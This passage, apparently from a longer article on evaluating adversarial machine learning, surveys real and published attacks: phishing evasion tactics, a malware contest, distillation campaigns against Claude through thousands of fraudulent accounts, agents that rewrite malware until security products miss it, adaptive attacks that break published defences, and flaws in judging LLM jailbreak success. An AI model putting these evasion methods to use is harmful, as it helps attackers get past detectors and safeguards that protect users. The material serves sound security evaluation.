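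Poisoning can also come through a pretrained model. Almost half of the participants (48.1%) took a model that someone else had trained and adapted it to their task. A company that does this can inherit a backdoor from the public data used to train the original model, even if it keeps its own data completely private.

### What phishers did in July 2022

Attackers may not use every attack that their access makes possible. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the logs of the commercial phishing detector to see what real phishers had tried. They looked at the 40 websites that phishers imitated most in July 2022. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and sent the 9,174 it could not classify confidently to human analysts.

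Two of the researchers looked through these uncertain pages and asked of each one whether it could be an adversarial example. They stopped when they had 100 candidates, after 4,600 pages. The pages they discarded had confused the detector only because they looked unlike its training data. A company might have introduced a new logo, for example, or kept changing its background, as Netflix does. The researchers then worked out which tactics the phishers had used on the 100 candidates:

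| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login text, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tactics. Six pages had neither the company's logo nor its name. Many of the tactics stop software from reading the text in an image, something phishers have done for decades.

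None of these tactics requires a gradient, but a phisher could have used one. A program that searches for changes that lower a detector's score might also blur the logo, and the page could look the same as one blurred by hand. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that nobody can be certain without asking the phisher, but they think gradients are unlikely because phishers had easier methods that worked to some extent.

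Their sample also leaves out the most successful attacks. A phisher who makes the detector's score as low as possible, as in the framework of Biggio and colleagues, produces a page that the detector allows with high confidence. No analyst sees that page, so it can't be among the 9,174. To find such pages, the company would have to check a random sample of those it had allowed. If one in 5,000 were an attack, the analysts would have to check an average of 5,000 pages for each attack they found.

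### Incident records and a malware contest

Public records contain few attacks of the kind researchers study. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports of failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. Two years earlier, the research firm Gartner had predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples.

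The search probably missed some cases, because a journalist writing about a scam would be unlikely to use either term. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the numbers are also low because few systems give outsiders enough access. They also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers were spread evenly around 50, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis as too uninformative.

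Records will also misrepresent how common each kind of attack is if defenders notice some kinds more easily than others. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 attacks are elaborate and 800 are simple, and that defenders notice 5% of the elaborate ones and half of the simple ones. They would record 10 elaborate attacks and 400 simple ones, so elaborate attacks would make up only 2.4% of recorded attacks, compared with 20% of all attacks. Records can therefore show that simple attacks are common, but not that elaborate ones are rare.

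Contests avoid part of this problem because the organisers see every submission. In the 2020 malware contest, defenders first submitted detectors that had to catch at least 90% of the malware in a hidden test set, flag no more than 1% of harmless programs, and answer within five seconds. Attackers then received 50 malicious Windows programs, which they could change in any way that kept the malicious behaviour intact. They could submit a changed program to the detectors and see how probable each detector rated it to be malware.

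Ceschin and colleagues beat every detector with a simple technique: they hid the malware inside other programs. The winning defence, by Quiring and colleagues, still stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted, but most contestants had not found a method this good. That figure would poorly predict the detector's performance once other attackers had read about the winning attack.

The contest tested detectors rather than complete products. The winning defence examined programs without running them, and a company may add checks that run them. The contestants also saw exact probabilities, which many real attackers don't. The result shows that a simple attack can defeat a detector built with attackers in mind, but the contest did not measure how often such attacks get past a commercial pipeline.

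### Copying language models through thousands of accounts

Model extraction can be easier to observe than evasion because it takes many queries. Some companies train language models on the outputs of a competitor's model, a form of extraction known as distillation. Developers also use distillation legitimately, to make smaller versions of their own models.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors of copying its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Google and OpenAI also complained of such campaigns by Chinese companies that month, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic reported much higher numbers in September 2026 in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. Each count in the table is a minimum, and an exchange is one request with its answer.

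| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, from May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, from May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |

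These budgets are far larger than those in most research. Thirty of the 40 extraction papers that Grosse and colleagues compared needed at most 100,000 queries, while Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million a day. But the attacks in those papers aim to copy classifiers, while these companies wanted skills such as programming and reasoning. Anthropic also found in its own research that distillation can bring large gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected.

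The counts come from Anthropic's own monitoring, and Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with the accused companies and supports restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. It linked the February campaigns to particular companies through network addresses, request details and, in some cases, evidence from other firms that had seen the same activity.

Limiting requests per account would achieve little against an attacker with thousands of accounts. Lawfare describes a June accusation that Alibaba used more than 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, so a daily limit of 50 would not have affected the average account. At the campaign's later peak, more than 3,500 accounts each sent about 850 requests a day. With a limit of 50, Alibaba would have needed about 60,000 accounts to sustain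 that volume, which would cost more but may be within reach for a company of its size.

Moonshot used even fewer exchanges per account. Anthropic reports that Moonshot secretly passed its own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers the answers, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period it sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or about 56 per account. A defence like PRADA needs about 100 queries from a customer before it can run its test, so it would not have run on the average account.

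This method also disguises the attacker's extraction queries at no extra cost. Schwarzer and colleagues proposed hiding extraction queries among ordinary ones, but the attacker would have to pay for the ordinary ones. Moonshot's customers supplied ordinary requests, which also served as the extraction queries. Some networks that resell access to Claude also mix extraction queries with ordinary traffic. Anthropic found one such network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

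SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Such a buyer sees outputs without sending any queries, a setting Grosse and colleagues had urged researchers to study. Query limits cannot constrain the buyer, because each user who produced the transcripts may have stayed well within the limit.

Anthropic says that a single request in these campaigns often looks harmless. It recognised the campaigns by patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. But after Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

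Better defences can still reduce the damage. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026), Anthropic estimates from early evidence that new defences cut the amount of data harvested by 90% to 99%. A cut of that size would have left Alibaba with between 1.5 million and 15 million of its 151 million exchanges. The estimate may be too optimistic if some attackers have switched to methods that Anthropic doesn't recognise, because their exchanges would continue uncounted.

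One case fits the view that attackers take the easiest route. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because the safeguards made the results worse. Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model because its employees thought these had weaker safeguards.

### AI agents and the price of expertise

Copying a language model on this scale takes money and organisation. Attacks on detectors may need few queries but a lot of expert work, as in the 2021 phishing contest. AI agents can now do some of that work. Anthropic describes break-ins between December 2025 and August 2026 in which attackers used Claude. A political activist, several criminals and a state-backed spy each attacked many victims, in campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. In one case, an attacker with a single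 stolen developer credential gained full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

The case closest to research on evasion involves a Russian-speaking espionage group that used feedback from real security products to evade them. Its agents monitored whether the products detected the group's malware. When one did, the agents changed the malware and tested it again until no product detected it.

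It also weakens Konstantin Berlin's argument that Sophos could force attackers to rewrite their tools within hours. If agents do the rewriting, attackers lose much less when they are blocked. Anthropic suggests that capable attackers could now, at least in theory, get around new detection rules faster than defenders can write them.

Anthropic also considers security through obscurity no longer viable, because AI makes unusual computer systems easy for an intruder to understand. This claim is about company networks, where an intruder can often read documentation and settings. An agent that sees only a detector's verdicts has much less information and would still have to discover hidden features or preprocessing steps through queries.

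Cheaper expertise could change which attack is most profitable, even if it lowers every attack's cost by the same proportion. In the invented phishing example, the elaborate attack became more profitable than the simpler one at about 580 pages. If agents cut the cost of preparing both attacks by 90%, that threshold would fall to about 58 pages, because the elaborate attack would still earn an extra $18 per page.

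Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, and says they are not typical of misuse. They don't show what the attackers would have achieved without AI, or how well agents carry out the attacks in research papers. Testers could measure how well agents do by giving them and human experts the same published attacks and the same complete target system, then comparing success rates, working hours and costs.

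## When a result about a weak attacker is uninformative

A test against a weak attacker can look like the realistic one because outsiders usually have little access to deployed systems, but how much we can learn from it depends partly on the outcome. If the attack succeeds, stronger attackers can succeed too, but a failed attack doesn't rule that out. The result can also mislead if the attacker is less weak than the paper suggests, or if the researchers measured success in a way that hides the worst cases.

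### Defences tested on attackers who did not adapt

Some defences try to detect altered images instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten such detectors from seven papers. Six did much worse than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know the detector existed, because the designers had tested them with weak attacks. One detector caught 99% of images altered by simple methods. Against a better attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of unaltered images.

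Detectors that did well against an unaware attacker could still fail against one who knew about them. Another detector, which added a class for altered images to the classifier, caught 98.5% of the unaware attacker's altered digits. An attacker who knew about the detector could treat the added class as one more to avoid, and succeeded every time.

Carlini and Wagner also measured how much the attacker had to change the image:

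| Attacker | Average change without the detector | Average change with it |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the parameters | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Knows the training method, but has a surrogate trained on other images | 5.1 | 5.3 |

The detector forced attackers to make changes 4% to 10% larger, while hiding the parameters more than doubled the change they needed. Researchers who tested an informed attacker on the undefended model and an uninformed one on the defended model would report that the required change rose from 2.05 to 5.3. They would wrongly credit the detector with an increase that came almost entirely from hiding the parameters.

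Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detectors, but one detector caught 60% of the images from the first attack they designed against it, so they had to design another.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness against attackers who knew the defence, but the attacks they tested with were often too weak to support that claim. Seven of the defences relied on gradient masking.

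One of these defences randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers tested an attack that allowed for a few of the possible resizings, which left the classifier 32.8% accurate. They dismissed an attack covering many more as computationally impossible. But an attacker doesn't need to try them all. If t is a random resizing and f is the score the attacker wants to raise, the gradient of the average score is the average of the gradients, which the attacker can estimate from n samples:

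∇E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x)).

With this method, Athalye and colleagues reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero.

Another defence changed how the classifier represented the brightness of each pixel. In its designers' tests, the classifier kept 80% accuracy against a fully informed attacker, but only 67% against adversarial images computed on a different model. An informed attacker could have used those images too, so the informed attack must have been poor. A better attack cut accuracy to 30%. A similarly trained model without the new representation kept 47%.

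By 2020, nearly all papers on defences included an attack designed for the defence. Even so, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke all 13 defences they examined, using only known techniques. Many of the original papers had reused an attack that worked against an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. All but one of the teams behind the defences acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and the other didn't reply.

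| Year of the re-test | Defences | Papers that had tried adaptive attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10 | Almost none | All ten evaded |
| 2018 | 9 | About a third | Six broken completely and one partly |
| 2020 | 13 | Nearly all | All 13 broken at least partly |

In total, 30 of the 32 defences failed at least partly. We can't use this as a failure rate for all defences, because Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs to illustrate different ideas, and Athalye and colleagues left out two defences with mathematical proofs.

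The two defences that survived in 2018 both used adversarial training, in which the model learns from altered images. They were only 47% and 15% accurate under attack, so they survived only in the sense that their designers had not overstated how robust they were. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts adversarial training among the defences that withstand adaptive attacks, but says that it scales poorly to larger models and protects only against the kind of change used in training.

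According to *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the pattern has continued with language models, where the original tests of some defences overestimated their robustness.

### Privacy measured on the average record

Tests of privacy defences can fail in the same way, and averaging their results can also hide harm to particular people. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) found both problems in research on membership inference.

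Researchers usually have an attacker guess, for every record in a dataset, whether the model trained on it. They set the threshold so that the attacker wrongly identifies only 0.1% of the records outside the training set as members, then report the share of actual members it finds. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, a strong attack found 4% of the members. With 25,000 pictures in the training set and 25,000 outside it, that is 1,000 correct identifications and 25 false ones.

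Aerni and colleagues then calculated the rate for each picture, using 20,000 models trained on different random halves of the collection. For the most vulnerable picture, the attack succeeded 99.9% of the time. The most vulnerable pictures were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as people labelled "truck" or a boat on land. A model can hardly learn a wrong label from other pictures, so it has to memorise the mislabelled picture.

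To show how badly an average can mislead, Aerni and colleagues invented a "defence" that announces whether one particular person's record was in the training data and reveals nothing else. For a dataset D with |D| records, any attack on it satisfies

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + 1/|D|.

The defence always exposes the same person, but with 50,000 records the attacker's advantage is at most 0.002 percentage points, so the defence looks almost perfect. Adding records makes it look even better.

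Aerni and colleagues re-tested five real defences. Training thousands of models for each would have taken too much computation, so they planted 500 records designed to be especially vulnerable and trained 64 models per defence. The attack found these records at 2 to more than 50 times the rate it found ordinary ones.

One of the five defences trains its final model only on synthetic images. It looked the most private when the researchers averaged over ordinary records, but it was the second worst on mislabelled records, 72.2% of which the attack identified. Another defence, HAMP, replaces the model's confidence scores with random ones that keep only the order of the classes. The standard attack, which relies on those scores, found 2.1% of members. An attack that ignored the scores and checked whether the model correctly classified 18 slightly altered copies of each picture found nearly three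 times as many.

The researchers also compared the five defences with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one record. Its strength depends on a number ε, because the attacker's true positive rate can be at most about e^ε times the false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, an ε of 1 limits the attacker to finding 0.27% of members, while an ε of 8 gives a limit above 100%, which is practically no limit.

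Aerni and colleagues tested differential privacy with so little noise that ε exceeded 100 million, which made the guarantee worthless. It still exposed at most about a fifth as many vulnerable records as the other defences of similar accuracy. Designers of defences without guarantees often justify them as more accurate than differential privacy. Aerni and colleagues found that the papers had made this comparison with poorly tuned versions of differential privacy.

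These experiments used a single dataset, and the planted records may be more extreme than those in some real collections. The strongest attack on one defence also needed access to part of the model's internals. But if a hospital promises to protect every patient, a low average isn't enough to show that its system does so.

### Weak attackers with hidden strengths

A paper may call its attacker weak because the attacker can't see the target's parameters, yet give that attacker something just as useful. Apruzzese and colleagues found an example in the 2019 work on hiding one image inside another. Its "black-box" attack targeted an unknown model, but that model was trained on the same dataset as the model in the white-box test.

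In this case the shared data probably mattered little, because the attack exploits how the system shrinks images. Shared data can matter a great deal when an attack depends on a surrogate, as Suciu and colleagues found with their digit classifier. Carlini and Wagner avoided sharing data by training the target on half of the images and the surrogate on the other half. Even this setup favors the attacker, because few outsiders can collect data of the same size and quality as the target's.

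Researchers can also measure how much a hidden strength affects an attack's results. In the privacy tests by Aerni and colleagues, the attacker trained models to imitate the target, and these models shared 49,500 training pictures with the target. The researchers disclosed this overlap, compared it with a setting that had less overlap, and found that the results hardly changed.

The insider in the 2023 hospital paper knows only part of the access log, but Eykholt and colleagues point out that everything this attacker believes about the log is true. A real nurse would lack that advantage, having to guess which records colleagues had opened and often guessing wrong. The paper didn't test an attacker with mistaken information.

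The hospital paper also justified giving the attacker complete knowledge of the detection model by noting that an attacker can infer such details from queries. This argument assumes instead that hospital staff have a way to query the detector. A paper that uses it should count the queries against the attacker's budget and explain how the attacker can send them.

### Elaborate attacks where simple ones would do

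A weak attacker may succeed, but only by a method nobody would choose, so Apruzzese and colleagues urge caution about such results.

If the winners of the 2021 phishing contest had published their 320-query method as an attack by a tightly constrained outsider, the result would have been correct. But it would matter in practice mainly for systems that allow at least 320 queries and fewer than 9,982. With 9,982 queries, an attacker could use the fourth-place team's method, which probably took less work.

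Researchers can test whether an elaborate method is worthwhile by running a simple one under the same limits, much as Mao and colleagues did when they tried random patterns on commercial image services.

Apruzzese and colleagues add that an attack is unlikely to become common if a company can stop it with a simple rule, even if it works at first. For example, if every page from a new attack contains the same strange patch of colour, the company can block pages that contain it without making its model more robust, a defence that testing the model alone would not reveal.

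An elaborate attack can still be worth publishing because it may reveal how a model fails, but its success is not evidence that criminals will use it.

### What tests on unaware attackers are good for

Carlini and colleagues saw no justification for testing a defence against attackers who don't know about it, but Apruzzese and colleagues defend one such test, in *FlowLens* (Barradas, Santos and colleagues, 2021). *FlowLens* presents a system that runs on programmable network switches. According to the paper, operators can use the system to recognise botnet traffic, hidden channels in video streams, or visits to particular websites. Its developers tested it against unaware attackers first and better-informed ones afterwards.

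Apruzzese and colleagues concede that it was no surprise when the unaware attackers failed. The result is useful mainly because the developers didn't stop there. Suppose a system catches 95% of attacks by people who don't know about it and 40% of attacks by people who do. If a share q of attackers know, it catches

(1 − q) × 95% + q × 40%

of all attacks. That is 89.5% when a tenth of attackers know, and 62% when three-fifths do. With both figures, an operator can estimate how quickly protection will decline as word spreads. With only the first, the operator knows how the system performs until attackers find out.

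A reviewer of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper agreed that attackers with perfect knowledge are rare, but wanted the paper to distinguish two kinds of defence. The reviewer considered it reasonable to aim for a defence that is robust when the attacker can only send queries, but unreasonable to aim for one that works only because the attacker doesn't know what the defender is doing.

Apruzzese and colleagues accepted the distinction. They replied that they would welcome defences that withstand attackers with perfect knowledge, but that reviewers shouldn't reject a paper merely because its attacker knows less, as long as the authors can show that such an attacker is likely.

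Researchers can tell the two kinds of defence apart by giving query-only attackers a full description of the defence, but not its parameters. For example, Blacklight, which monitors queries, resisted attacks only until Feng and colleagues adapted them to such detectors, still using only queries. Athalye and colleagues similarly say that an attacker should at least know the model's architecture and training algorithm and be able to send queries.

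They also object to artificial limits on the attacker's computing power, such as a maximum of a few thousand attack steps. Eykholt and colleagues blame this standard for isolating the model from the system around it. Each of the 31 defences against evasion they examined in a popular IBM toolkit either filtered the model's inputs or tried to make the model more robust. The two positions are easier to reconcile if we ask who imposes the limit. An attacker with a copy of the model can ignore a tester's limit on attack steps, but would have to find a way around a company's limit on queries.

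An unaware attacker should still be an expert, because a test with incompetent attackers would make any defence look good. When another reviewer asked whether different degrees of expertise call for different threat models, Apruzzese and colleagues said no. They recommend stating what the attacker knows about the system and assuming expertise in the field, such as knowledge of how web pages or Windows programs work.

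### When success is hard to define

All these comparisons assume that we can tell when an attack has succeeded. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a picture of a dog no longer gets the label "dog", and a limit on changes to each pixel, such as 8 levels out of 255, determines which altered pictures count. Rando and colleagues argue that research on language models has lost this clarity. Developers want a model to be helpful and harmless, but people disagree about which answers are harmful, and researchers rarely limit what the attacker may write.

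It is harder to say which attackers are weak when studies differ in what they allow the strongest attacker to do. In research on image classifiers, even the strongest attacker usually isn't allowed to retrain the model, since anyone could make a classifier fail that way. Some research on language models allows retraining, because the attacker wants harmful information and doesn't mind if the model gets worse at other things. A success rate from such a study is little evidence of how well an outsider who can only send requests would do.

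Failed attacks are also harder to interpret. According to Rando and colleagues, people were still better than automated methods at finding worst-case inputs for language models in 2025. A defence that had withstood only automated attacks might therefore have faced a much weaker attacker than its designers assumed.

Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, which can distort the results. Suppose the judge detects 80 of every 100 harmful answers, and a defence uses a similar model to block those 80. The measured attack success rate is then zero, although 20 harmful answers got through. A judge can also overstate an attack's success by counting every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful.

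Companies also update their models without announcing it. If one group of researchers successfully attacks a commercial service in March and another group fails in May, the second group may have used a worse method or tested a different model.

Rando and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers think the problems look harder only because the field has moved from toy examples to real security. Others think that preventing one kind of behaviour should be simpler than classifying every possible image correctly. This second view may be right about building a defence, but having a narrower goal doesn't make the defence easier to measure if people disagree about which answers show the behaviour.

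Rando and colleagues want each paper to say whether it studies a real vulnerability or tries to advance scientific understanding. For a real vulnerability, a demonstration can be valuable without a precise success rate if the harm is clear and immediate. For scientific understanding, they prefer narrow, exactly defined problems, such as attacks with a limit on pixel changes, even if real attackers would never respect that limit.

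### Questions to ask about a paper

A reader can check a paper's claims about a weak attacker with a few questions:

- Did the attackers know how the defence worked, and did they design their attack for it?
- Does the success rate hide much worse results for some people or some targets?
- What data, models or feedback did the attacker have that the description leaves out?
- How well would a simple attack do under the same limits?
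- How did the researchers decide that an attack had succeeded?

In an invented attack paper, a "black-box" attacker with 50 label-only queries gets 62% of phishing pages past a detector while still fooling human visitors. The attacker trains a surrogate model on the same 200,000 labelled pages as the detector. The 62% success rate therefore applies to someone who has obtained the company's data, perhaps a former employee.

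The researchers then train the surrogate on pages that anyone could collect, and the attack's success rate falls to 25%. They also try blurring the logos, with no surrogate and no queries, and 22% of the pages get through. For an outsider, the elaborate attack now beats blurring by three percentage points, or 15 pages out of 500. At $40 a page, that is $600, far less than the extra $10,400 that an elaborate attack cost to prepare in the earlier invented example. The company should deal with blurred logos first.

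A hypothetical paper tests a defence that resizes each page image by a random amount before classifying it. The defence cuts the share of pages that attackers with 1,000 queries get through from 70% to 4%, but these attackers use a standard attack and don't know about the resizing. Other attackers know how the defence works, though not which random values it will choose. They send each page several times, average the scores, and get 55% through with the same 1,000 queries. Against them, the defence lowers the success rate by 15 percentage points, rather than the 66 points measured with the standard attack.

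The original 4% could also have hidden a serious weakness. If phishers imitate 40 companies equally often, an average of 4% could mean 82% for one bank and 2% for each of the other 39 companies.

Suppose instead that the informed attackers get only 6% of their pages through, and no more than 8% for any company. The defence then works against outsiders with 1,000 queries, even if someone with the parameters could get 95% through. The company can rely on the defence as long as it keeps the parameters secret and can stop attackers from sending more queries through extra accounts.
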